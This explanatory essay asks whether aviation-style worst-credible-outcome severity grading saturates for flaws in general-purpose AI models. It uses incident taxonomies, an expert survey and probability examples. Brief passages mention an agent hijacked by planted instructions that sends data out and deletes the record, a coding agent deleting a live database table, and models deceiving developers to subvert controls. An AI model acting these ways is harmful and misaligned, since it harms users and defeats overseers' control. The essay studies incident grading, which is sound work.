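# Whether worst-credible-outcome grading stays bounded for general-purpose AI systems

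## Grading an AI event by the harm it could have caused

Safety organisations routinely give cases, such as a near-collision on a runway or a software fault, a severity grade based on how bad the harm is. A common scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Some organisations grade only the harm that happened. Others, including aviation and defence authorities, also grade the worst credible outcome, which is the most serious harm the case could realistically have led to.

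To judge what could realistically have happened, a grader has to know the setting. Air traffic authorities know it because they run the towers and write the procedures. A general-purpose AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, and people use it in settings that its developer did not individually choose. The method is therefore difficult to carry over from aviation to AI, because a grader asking what an error in such a system could have led to has no single setting to examine.

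### Why safety fields count harm that did not happen

Suppose two aircraft on a runway miss each other because one pilot swerves at the last second. Nobody is hurt, so a grade for actual harm would be 1. The *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), the safety manual for the air traffic arm of the US Federal Aviation Administration, rates such an event "Hazardous", the second-highest of five levels, which includes accidents avoided narrowly and by chance. Only an accident with at least one death ranks higher. The lower levels depend on the margin that remained. An event is "Major" if someone had to act promptly but a crash never became imminent, and "Minor" if there was ample time or distance.

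Events are graded by the harm they could have caused because near-misses and accidents tend to share causes. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) studied near-miss reporting for the US Department of Defense, which hopes to find precursors common to near-misses and mishaps. The US Navy's Naval Safety Command goes further, telling investigators that the latent failures behind a class A mishap, the most serious kind, are often present in similar near-misses, and that they should analyse both with the same rigour. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the causes are shared, because an investigator would learn little from a near-miss that came about in a way no accident could.

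Another reason is that serious aviation accidents are so rare that an analyst may have none to count. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) therefore allows analysts to start from precursor events, such as runway incursions and losses of separation between aircraft, and use them to predict effects at every level of severity.

The first use of a potential-harm grade is to sort cases by urgency. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, sets out a method for scoring past events, including those that had no consequences. The analyst asks what the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated, and how effective the remaining barriers against that accident were. A four-by-four matrix converts the two answers into a value between 1 and 2,500. An airline can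 use the value to decide whether to investigate, and add up the values over a period to see whether risk is rising. ICAO notes that the most credible outcome differs subtly from the worst one. If an aircraft nearly runs off the end of a runway, the most credible outcome might be a damaged aircraft and some injuries, while the worst might be the death of everyone aboard.

Reporting rules for AI give much less weight to potential harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The EU AI Act's duty to report a "serious incident" rests mainly on realised harm, with a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen otherwise. One clause of SB 53, California's law on frontier models, also covers potential harm. It requires developers to report a model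 that deceives them to subvert their controls if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even when no harm has followed. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near-misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect near-misses to detect danger.

Some of that reluctance may come from the purpose of the rules. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish reporting for safety learning from reporting for accountability, and observe that few systems manage both, because people who fear a fine stop volunteering reports. A grade for potential harm suits learning but is an awkward basis for a penalty, since the harm did not happen.

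Repair requires different information again. A developer fixes a tendency in a model, and uses the severity grade to help decide how soon. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve channels for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that an effective fix requires knowing the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most reporting channels collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. A developer who receives such a report lacks details needed for the repair and much of what a grader would need to judge potential harm.

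### Events, flaws and hazards

An event is one occurrence at a known time and place, with known users and consequences. A flaw is a model's lasting tendency to err in a certain way, present wherever people use the model. Wei and Heim likewise treat flaws as conditions of a system, and incidents as events that did harm or could have done so. Longpre and colleagues define flaws more broadly, as any conditions or behaviours through which a system can breach an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under either definition, a flaw can exist for years before anyone is harmed.

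A near-miss is an event that came close to causing harm but did not. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), a report on American health care, lists chance, prevention and mitigation as possible reasons the harm was avoided. The distinction matters to a grader because a safeguard that worked, such as a pharmacist catching the wrong dose, may work again, whereas a patient who happened to skip the dose was only lucky.

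A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Defence engineers assign the severity grade to the hazard. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), a military standard that later editions have replaced, bases this grade on the consequences of "the worst credible mishap that could be caused by a specific hazard". It defines a mishap as an unplanned event or series of events that results in death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

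The grade then depends on which outcomes count as "credible". Under the FAA's air traffic manual, an effect is credible if it is reasonable to expect it under the conditions that define the "system state", and within 30 years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system. "Possible is not necessarily the same as credible," the FAA warns. The system state describes circumstances such as the weather, the amount of traffic and whether the runway is dry or contaminated. The safety panel must also allow for the controls already in operation and consider how many would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe. A panel can rule out many disasters this way, but only because it starts with a written description of the system.

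The resulting grade measures severity, not risk. FAA panels grade severity without regard to likelihood, then estimate likelihood separately. The worst credible effect is often very unlikely, so a milder but more frequent effect of the same hazard may carry a higher risk, and panels have to document both. Some rules also exclude effects whose probability falls below a numerical threshold.

The most widely used vocabulary for AI events comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The term "AI incident" in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) covers only actual harm. An AI hazard is an event, series of events or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems "could plausibly lead to ...". Near-misses therefore count as hazards. The harms covered are injury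 or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

A *serious* AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
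- a serious violation of human rights or of the same legal duties
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment
- a disruption of a community or society that may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources

One plausible death is therefore enough. Perset and Aranda set no threshold for "plausibly" and offer nothing like the FAA's system state. They call the assessment of seriousness highly context-dependent and leave it to each jurisdiction. A regulator could fill the gap for a chess program or a parking camera by looking at the product, but a general-purpose model has no single context on which to base the assessment.

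### A scale for reported harm

The *AI Incident Tracker*, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), grades AI incidents on a five-level scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about alleged AI harms. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. A language-model pipeline from the company Arcola AI reads the reports on each incident and rates it in 13 categories of harm. Ten of these, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

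The tracker rates harm reported in individual incidents. It rates an incident "negligible" in any category where no harm was reported, so a near-miss that harmed nobody would get the lowest rating. It does not cover diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. MIT reports that the pipeline agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but cautions that voluntary reporting skews the sample.

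The underlying data are slightly more detailed than the public scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an export of the tracker with ten categories, each rated for direct, indirect and inferred severity. At 30 ratings per incident, the export's 44,940 ratings cover 1,498 incidents. The ratings run from 0 to 5, and the paper's analysis of how harm is concentrated treats 0 as no recorded harm. Even the inferred ratings start from information about one incident, so a grader could not tell from them what the same fault might do elsewhere.

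An older CSET scale, still on the AI Incident Database, combines actual and potential harm in a single grade. Its "Moderate" level covers both people a system injured and people it nearly injured, so someone who sees only the level cannot tell whether anyone was hurt. It is therefore better to grade the two separately.

### What "bounded" means

On a five-level scale, the grade cannot exceed 5, however alarming the imagined outcome. The worry about general-purpose AI is saturation, where so many cases get the top grade that the scale no longer distinguishes them. Here, grading stays "bounded" if it does not saturate.

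Saturation makes grades less useful for deciding which flaws to repair first. Suppose a developer has 100 flaws spread evenly over the five grades. Two flaws then have different grades in 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs, about 81%. If 95 of the flaws instead get a 5 and the other five get a 4, the grades differ in only 475 pairs, about 10%, and engineers need some other reason for nearly every choice between two repairs. Each of the 95 top grades might be defensible on its own, so checking grades one at a time can't reveal saturation, which is a property of the whole set.

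How soon worst-credible grades crowd at the top level depends partly on how the levels are worded. In the FAA's air traffic manual, one death in an accident is catastrophic. The FAA's agency-wide policy reserves that level for three or more deaths, or for the loss of a manned aircraft with at least one death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale adapted in part from CSET's taxonomy. Level 4 on that scale runs from mass casualties up to a million deaths, or from $100 million to $10 billion in financial loss. A single death therefore reaches the top level in the air traffic manual but falls below level 4 in the survey, so anyone who claims that worst-credible grades will crowd at 5 has to specify the scale.

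### A misplaced decimal point

Suppose a language model sometimes misplaces the decimal point when it converts units. A home baker asks it to convert 8 ounces of flour to grams, and it answers 22.7 instead of about 227. The baker sees that this is only a couple of spoonfuls and checks the packet.

The actual harm is easy to grade because the time, place, user and consequence are all known. The user lost a minute, so the grade is 1. Potential harm is nearly as easy to grade if the grader considers only this baker, who would have ruined a cake by trusting the answer. ICAO would have an airline grade an event this way, since its method assesses the risk of the one event and leaves out all similar events.

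But the baker's conversation is also evidence of a flaw that is present in every other conversation with the same model. Someone on a hospital ward may ask it to convert half a milligram of a drug into micrograms. The right answer is 500, but if the model puts the decimal point one place too far to the right, it will answer 5,000, which is ten times the dose. Whether a patient could credibly die of that depends on the drug, on whether a pharmacist checks the figure, and on whether any hospital uses the model in this way. A panel applying the FAA's test would look these things up in its description of the system. Here there is no such description, so the grader can assume almost any setting.

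So a grader can correctly give the same transcript a 1 or, on a scale where a single death is catastrophic, a 5. It takes a further argument to show that almost every error would reach the top grade in the same way. The developer who receives the baker's complaint may know little more than the model's name, but still has to grade it.

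## The argument that almost any error deserves the top grade

The developer who receives the baker's complaint has to grade a flaw, and an argument for giving it the top grade runs as follows:

1. People use the model in very many contexts, and in some of them the stakes are high.
2. A flaw in the model is present in all of those contexts.
3. In at least one of them, the flaw could credibly contribute to grave harm.
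4. The flaw's grade is the worst credible outcome over all the contexts.
5. Therefore the flaw gets the top grade.

Nothing in these steps is specific to decimal points. If they hold for nearly every flaw in the model, nearly every flaw gets a 5 and the scale can't distinguish between most of them.

Premise 4 does most of the work, because it turns the grade into a maximum. Write S(f, c) for the worst credible severity of flaw f in context c. The grade is then

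G(f) = max S(f, c), over every context c in which people use the model.

The grade is set by the worst credible outcome in any context, so examining another context can raise it but never lower it, and harmless uses can't offset a lethal one. The grade therefore depends on how many contexts the grader examines as well as on the flaw. Suppose a flaw could lead to a death in one context out of every thousand. A grader who examines 10 contexts picked at random has about a 1% chance of finding a lethal one. With 1,000 contexts the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%.

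Premise 3 has to be true of nearly every flaw individually, because a flaw with no dangerous context keeps its low grade however long the list of contexts grows. A convincing story about a dangerous unit-conversion error doesn't show that confusing two minor composers could also be dangerous.

### Whether a flaw is present everywhere

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Longpre and colleagues say that billions of people use general-purpose systems, and that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when a system is used in contexts they never considered. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey of 272 experts, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI becomes part of systems that make critical decisions. The premise requires only that some contexts are high-stakes, and use in a few hospitals would satisfy it.

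Premise 2 is false as it stands, because many flaws appear only with certain prompts, languages or tools. The model might misplace the decimal point when converting ounces to grams but not when converting inches to centimetres. The error might not appear in a product that passes arithmetic to a calculator. "The model" is also a loose term. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. A flaw in one mode of one version affects only people who use it.

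In Wei and Heim's account, a flaw becomes a prerequisite for an incident only once some situation exposes it. The flaw may be in every copy of the model even though most users never encounter it.

The argument can still hold under a weaker premise, that the flaw appears in enough contexts for at least one to be dangerous. Suppose it appears in one context out of a hundred. If a model is used in 10,000 contexts, the flaw appears in 100 of them, and the chance that at least one is lethal drops from near certainty to about 10%. If the model is used in a million contexts, the flaw appears in 10,000, and the chance is again above 99.99%. Limiting the flaw to a small fraction of contexts may therefore change little for a very widely used model.

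These figures assume that the contexts where the flaw appears are as dangerous as the rest, which is often wrong. A flaw confined to rhyming verse will almost never appear where it could hurt anyone. A flaw confined to a language that few of the developer's testers speak could be more dangerous than average, since it might go unnoticed for longer. Some flaws also reach further than premise 2 assumes. Longpre and colleagues mention "universal" flaws, which can affect many general-purpose systems at once. The objection therefore works against giving the top grade to flaws tied to harmless tasks, but it is much weaker for broad flaws, such as errors in arithmetic.

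### Contributing to harm and causing it

The word in premise 3 is "contribute", which is weaker than "cause". A conversion error can't kill a patient unless people trust the figure and miss the error. A grader who counted only the harm that a chatbot's answer did unaided would rarely give any of its errors a high grade.

Counting every contribution, however slight, would instead make premise 3 true but uninformative for the developer, because a patient grader could construct a chain of events from any flaw to a serious accident. Suppose a model writes letters that are a little too formal. Someone could use it to write to an estranged brother, who could take offence, drive off angry and crash. The FAA's rule that an outcome can be possible without being credible is meant to exclude such chains.

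Experts differ over where to stop between these extremes. In comments published with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert counted the distant contribution of competition between developers in full, calling it a major factor in cases of AI-assisted suicide because it favours chatbots that say whatever keeps users talking. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of doing harm, attributing nearly all the harm to other risks that follow from it.

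A defender of premise 3 can reply that people who study accidents have always counted contributing causes. Wei and Heim's list of harms to which general-purpose systems have contributed includes a $25.6 million fraud, although people set out to steal the money. A grading method that ignored such cases because a human was also to blame would miss much of what it is meant to catch. This is a good reply, but it only rules out requiring the system to be the sole cause. The grader still needs some test for excluding contributions too small to count, such as whether the harm would have happened anyway.

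The plausibility of premise 3 also depends on the scale. One expert in the survey recalled an anecdote about a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code, that deleted a table from a live database. The expert estimated the damage at perhaps thousands of dollars for a small company, but said the same error in a database of passenger records at the FAA or the US Transportation Security Administration would cause "mayhem". On the survey's scale, a loss below $10,000 is a 1. A breakdown in air travel might be a 3 or a 4, depending on how far it spread. A 5, the top grade, would require about $100 billion in losses or the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. The change of context therefore raises the grade by two or three levels, but not to a 5.

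On the FAA's air traffic scale, where one death is enough for the top grade, premise 3 is plausible for any flaw that can corrupt a number, an instruction or a diagnosis. On the survey's scale, it may hold for a flaw that helps someone build a biological weapon, but is implausible for nearly all others.

### Grading an event and grading a flaw

Aviation graders begin with an event whose context is on record, whereas premise 4 requires a search of all contexts for the worst one. *Operational Risk Management* (Nisula, 2008) gives an example of how unclear the task becomes when the context is not fixed. Nisula worked on airline safety at Airbus and was presenting the work of the industry group behind the event-scoring method in ICAO's guidance. In the example, an airliner with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of a runway because a maintenance error has weakened its braking, and the only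 damage is a few blown tyres. An analyst could grade the blown tyres, the most likely accident or the worst one. Nisula asked whether an analyst who chooses the worst should also imagine a bigger aircraft, more passengers or a more critical airport.

The group decided that the analyst should keep to the single event. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, which sets out the method in European Union aviation law, similarly ties the grade to the facts. The grader picks the most likely type of accident, then estimates the potential loss of life from the aircraft's actual size and how close it was to populated areas.

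Graders can treat AI systems this way too. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for AI agents that an attacker has tried to hijack with planted instructions. At level 0, the agent does only what its user asked, or refuses the planted instruction. At level 6, it might send content to an outside address and then delete the record of sending it. The grade is the severity of the worst action in the agent's log, raised to 6 if the actions escalate. The scale separated cases that a pass-or-fail count had grouped together. Under one defence, that count showed no successful attacks, yet the agent had still leaked something beyond the permitted scope. This grade is a maximum, like the one in premise 4, but the grader takes it over a finite list of actions that happened, and so can check them all.

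Grading the baker's conversation as an event is just as manageable. The grader may vary only what luck or a safeguard decided, which here is whether the baker noticed the error, so the grade stays at 1.

A flaw doesn't come with a particular user, kitchen or date, so the grader has to supply them to judge how much harm it could do. The grader then goes from asking "what could this have led to?" to asking "what could something like this lead to?" It seems fair to consider a café owner who asks the same thing while baking for fifty people. A hobbyist weighing out curing salt for sausages, where ten times too much could poison a family, seems just as fair to include, and then a parent measuring a child's medicine, and then a nurse on a ward. Each case resembles the one before it, and nothing about the flaw determines where the grader should stop. Nisula warned of the same problem with past events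 in aviation, where analysts' ideas of which events count as "similar" are very subjective. The set of contexts is therefore already unlimited before the grader considers how bad an outcome might be.

One could object that premise 4 misapplies a method made for events. ICAO says that event scoring is valid only for things that have already happened, and that it wasn't designed for industries other than aviation. But this objection would limit developers to grading past conversations, which they can't repair. Nisula made the same point about airlines, arguing that no one can manage a historical event, so risk management has to deal with what the group called "safety issues". A safety issue, the closest thing aviation has to a flaw, is a lasting problem that usually underlies several events, such as poor de-icing at one airport.

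The group devised a separate method for these issues. The analyst estimates four things:

- how often the initial hazard arises
- how often the barriers fail to prevent a dangerous situation
- how often they fail to recover from it
- how severe the most probable accident would be

Before any of this, the analyst writes down what the issue covers. Nisula's example covers overruns due to poor braking after one particular maintenance error, on three types of aircraft, at any airport in the current route network or its typical alternates, during the winter of 2008–2009. Nisula held that analysts can assess safety issues because they can define their scope.

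Aviation therefore does assess lasting faults, and a developer may reasonably do the same. But aviation offers no precedent for assessing a fault with the scope left open, as premise 4 does. The best reply is that an airline can write down its scope because it chose its airports, while the developer of a general-purpose model never chose the hospital ward. It would be careless to leave the ward out merely because nobody has reported it. If people use the model for everything, then "everything" accurately describes its scope.

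I find no error of method in that reply, but it depends on a decision about where the system ends. A developer who publishes an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions under which a system is meant to operate, has decided differently. Even if the reply is accepted, Premise 4 also has the drawback of giving the same 5 to a flaw that could kill someone in one rare setting and a flaw that could kill someone in ten thousand common ones.

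### What 272 experts judged about whole domains

The survey of 272 experts may seem to support the argument directly, because the panel saw a substantial chance of catastrophe almost everywhere. It was a Delphi study, in which researchers put the same questions to a panel over several rounds and show members one another's anonymous answers between rounds so they can revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries, and each had either worked in a relevant role for at least two years or made at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

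The researchers divided AI risk into 24 domains, including fraud, loss of privacy, false information and environmental harm. Experts judged severity only in domains where they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per domain. According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group that published the severity data, the question was how likely each level of harm was to occur from the named risk over the next five years. Experts answered by spreading 100 points across the five levels, once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new AI-specific mitigations, and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

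The researchers anchored each level with descriptions of ten kinds of harm. Three of them run as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | For example, a city-wide power cut |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | For example, several towns without services |
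| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | For example, a nationwide internet blackout |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | For example, several countries without power |

The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion appeared when the researchers raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe, after participants in a pilot test pointed out that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The other columns cover property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy. Where several kinds of harm were possible, experts were to use the highest level that applied, so the survey also takes a maximum, in this case over kinds of harm.

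The panel gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, five domains stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Suppose a grader turned the business-as-usual answers into worst-credible grades, and counted an outcome as credible if the panel gave it at least a 10% chance. Eighteen domains would get a 5. If the other six got a 4, the grades would differ in 108 of the 276 possible pairs of domains, or 39%. With a 5% threshold, every domain would get a 5 and no pair would differ. Worst-credible grading would discard the variation in the underlying probabilities, which range from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities even among the five domains with the highest average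 severity. So saturation is a real possibility for grades of whole domains, at least if the panel's numbers are roughly right.

The survey's probability estimates may not be reliable. The researchers describe them as averages of subjective beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the comparison is of limited use.

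It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts meant to attribute to AI, which is the problem with "contribute" in premise 3 applied to a whole domain. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results on an online forum, where the commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks but only become associated with them, because people are building it into practically everything. One of the panel's experts raised a related problem with the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths or only the difference from what would happen under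 the most likely alternative, perhaps an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

Even perfectly calibrated numbers would be weak evidence about single errors. Several of the domains, such as competition between developers, concentration of power and failures of governance, do not consist of model errors. A domain can also reach the top level through the sum of many small harms. A hundred billion mistakes that cost a dollar each would meet the survey's financial threshold for catastrophe, although each would be graded 1. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted similarly thought that reporting forms have to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society.

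The baker's wrong answer would fall under "false information", which covers AI systems that inadvertently produce incorrect statements. The panel gave that domain a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Suppose the domain contains 10,000 flaws, each equally likely to lead to a catastrophe and independent of the others. Each flaw would then have about a 1 in 73,000 chance of leading to one. Or a single flaw might account for the entire 12.8%. The survey can't distinguish these cases, and in the second, the other 9,999 flaws wouldn't deserve the top grade.

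## Credible over one use, one deployment or all uses

The argument for giving almost every flaw a 5 depends on what the flaw could "credibly" lead to. When a system has millions of users, an outcome that is far-fetched in any one conversation can still be nearly certain to happen to someone within a year. Two graders could therefore agree on every fact about the misplaced decimal point and still disagree about whether a death is credible, because one is considering a single conversation and the other is considering all of them.

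### Defining the grade

To remove the ambiguity, a grader has to choose a threshold and an exposure. The threshold t is the lowest probability that counts as credible. The exposure E is the amount of use over which the grader measures that probability, such as one wrong answer, one hospital's use in a year, or everyone's use in a year. The grade of a flaw f is then

G(f, E) = the highest severity s for which P(f leads to harm of severity s or worse during E) ≥ t.

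Because of the words "or worse", a death also counts towards the probability of "at least a serious injury". The probability therefore never rises as s increases, and the grader can work up the scale until the probability falls below t. Suppose t is one in a million, and a single wrong answer has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a serious injury or worse and a one in 100 million chance of causing a death. The grade is then 4 on a scale that puts serious injury at 4 and death at 5.

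This makes the severity grade depend partly on likelihood, which FAA panels avoid, but the threshold only determines which outcomes are considered. A death that passes the threshold gets the same severity grade whether its probability is one in a million or one in ten.

### From one error to a billion

Let q be the chance that one conversion error leads to a death, and n the number of errors. If the errors are independent and equally dangerous, the chance that none leads to a death is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one death is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n.

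Suppose q is one in 100 million. That is a hundredth of a one-in-a-million threshold, so a grader who measures per error excludes death. Over a year, the same flaw looks like this:

| Errors in a year | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

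If the grader applies the one-in-a-million threshold to the whole year, a death becomes credible at about 100 errors. A higher threshold only raises the number of errors needed. With a threshold of 10% a year, a death becomes credible at about 10.5 million errors a year.

For small probabilities, requiring a probability of at least t over n errors is almost the same as requiring t/n per error. A grader who looks at one flaw in one year could therefore reach the same result either way by adjusting the threshold. The choice matters when the amount of use changes, because with a fixed threshold over all uses, rarer outcomes count as credible as n grows, while with a fixed threshold per error, the same outcomes count whatever n is.

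Applying the threshold to a year of errors instead of a single error can greatly change a whole set of grades. Suppose a developer has 100 flaws whose chances of killing someone, per error, run from one in 10,000 down to one in 100 trillion, with ten flaws in each factor of ten. If a death counts as credible when its chance is at least one in a million per error, 20 flaws get the grade for a death. If the developer applies the same threshold to a year in which each flaw produces 1,000 errors, 50 get it. At a million errors each, 80 do, and at a billion, all 100 do. On a scale where one death gets the top grade of 5, growth in use alone would then have given every flaw a 5.

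### What each exposure leaves out

A threshold per error keeps grades bounded because it ignores how often the error happens. Suppose one flaw kills once in 100,000 errors but produces only 1,000 errors a year, so it kills about one person a century. The conversion flaw kills once in 100 million errors but produces a billion a year, so it kills about ten people a year. Under a threshold of one in a million per error, death is a credible outcome only for the first flaw. An engineer who repaired flaws in order of grade would therefore fix that one first, even though the conversion flaw kills about 1,000 times as many people.

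A defender of worst-credible-outcome grading could fairly reply that frequency is rated separately, but then the developer must record the number of errors alongside the grade and use both.

A threshold over all uses accounts for frequency but mixes it with severity. A company that doubles its customers can raise the grades of its flaws without changing the model, while a smaller competitor with an identical flaw keeps a lower grade. The grade also depends on the period chosen. If each error has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a death, ten million errors a year give a 9.5% chance of at least one death over one year and 63% over ten.

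"One use" is also ambiguous. If a user converts fifty quantities in one conversation, the chance of a death could be fifty times as high per conversation as per conversion. A developer who wanted low grades could count each conversion as one use.

Averaging causes a more serious problem. Suppose one conversion error in 100,000 happens on a hospital ward, one in 1,000 of those kills a patient, and errors elsewhere never kill anyone. On average, one error in 100 million causes a death. But a hospital that receives one such error a year has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a death, which is a thousand times the threshold, so death is credible over that deployment even though it isn't credible for the average error. A recipe website could make the same error millions of times without a death becoming credible.

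The calculation also assumes that errors do harm independently. Suppose that deaths come in groups of ten, because hospitals copy one wrong figure into shared dosing software. With ten million errors a year and the same 0.1 expected deaths, the chance of any death falls from 9.5% to about 1%, but an accident would kill ten people rather than one. A grader who assumed independence could overstate the chance that anyone dies and overlook the chance that ten people die together.

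### How defence and aviation chose

Older safety fields met this problem with fleets of vehicles. In the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the later edition of the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, frequency means the actual or expected number of mishaps during a specified exposure. The exposure could be the life of one item, or a number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. An appendix offers example probability levels, as guidance and not as a requirement, and describes each level separately for one item and for a fleet:

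| Level | One item, over its life | Fleet or inventory | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
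| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Unlikely, but possible | Below 1 in a million |

A "remote" mishap is unlikely to happen to any particular vehicle, but an officer responsible for the whole fleet can reasonably expect one. How reasonable that expectation is depends on the size of the fleet. If each vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of the mishap over its life, a fleet of 100 vehicles has a 1% chance of at least one, and a fleet of 10,000 has a 63% chance. The Department of Defense therefore notes that users of the table should define the size of the fleet.

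The table's bottom row would not hold for a product with enough users. A mishap with a chance of one in two million per item is improbable by the table's numbers, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would probably never have one. If the items were instead 100 million chatbot accounts, the expected number of mishaps would be about 50.

The one-in-a-million boundary has a fairly casual origin. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 history of the standard by McAllister and Turner, traces it to work on munitions, where it "seemed unapproachable". A committee chose the numbers, and jumped from one in 1,000 to one in a million because it had too few levels to go down by factors of ten. McAllister and Turner add that the numbers in the 2000 edition applied to an individual item, while the 1993 edition hadn't specified whether they applied to an item or a fleet. The boundary is a reasonable convention for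 weapons, but its history gives no reason to apply it to a single answer from a chatbot.

Airliner certification has a stricter standard. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains that such a condition is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. Its average probability per flight hour must be on the order of one in a billion or less. The guidance accompanies the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that largely matches the European requirements.

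The verbal definition covers a whole fleet's lifetime, while the number covers one hour, so a failure can meet the number without meeting the definition. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours over its life, a failure with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour has a 9.5% chance of happening at least once. Over a billion hours, the chance is 63%, and it would be odd to say that nobody anticipates it. The FAA deals with this by not treating the number as sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

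The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing up an accident rate. In the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that systems caused 10% of them. That allowed one catastrophic system failure per ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every such failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds and allowed each kind to occur once per billion hours.

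The assumed number of failure types matters as much as the starting rate. If an aircraft had 1,000 types of catastrophic failure, each just within its limit, their combined rate would be one per million hours, which is the rate for all severe accidents that the regulators started from. A developer who set a limit for each flaw would have the same problem, and would also have to decide whether errors with ounces and errors with pounds count as one flaw or two.

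Aviation also uses probabilities differently from a credibility test. A manufacturer classifies a failure by its effects, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. Major failures may have a probability of up to about one in 100,000 per flight hour, hazardous ones one in 10 million, and catastrophic ones one in a billion. Showing that a catastrophic failure is rare enough can make it acceptable, but doesn't change its class. No single failure may be catastrophic, regardless of its probability, and the FAA treats failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as one failure.

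An AI developer could work in the same order, first grading a flaw 5 and then asking whether it is rare enough to leave in place. Many flaws might still be graded 5, but the developer could use the probabilities to tell which of them need attention. Getting those probabilities is the hard part, and aviation has two advantages in doing so.

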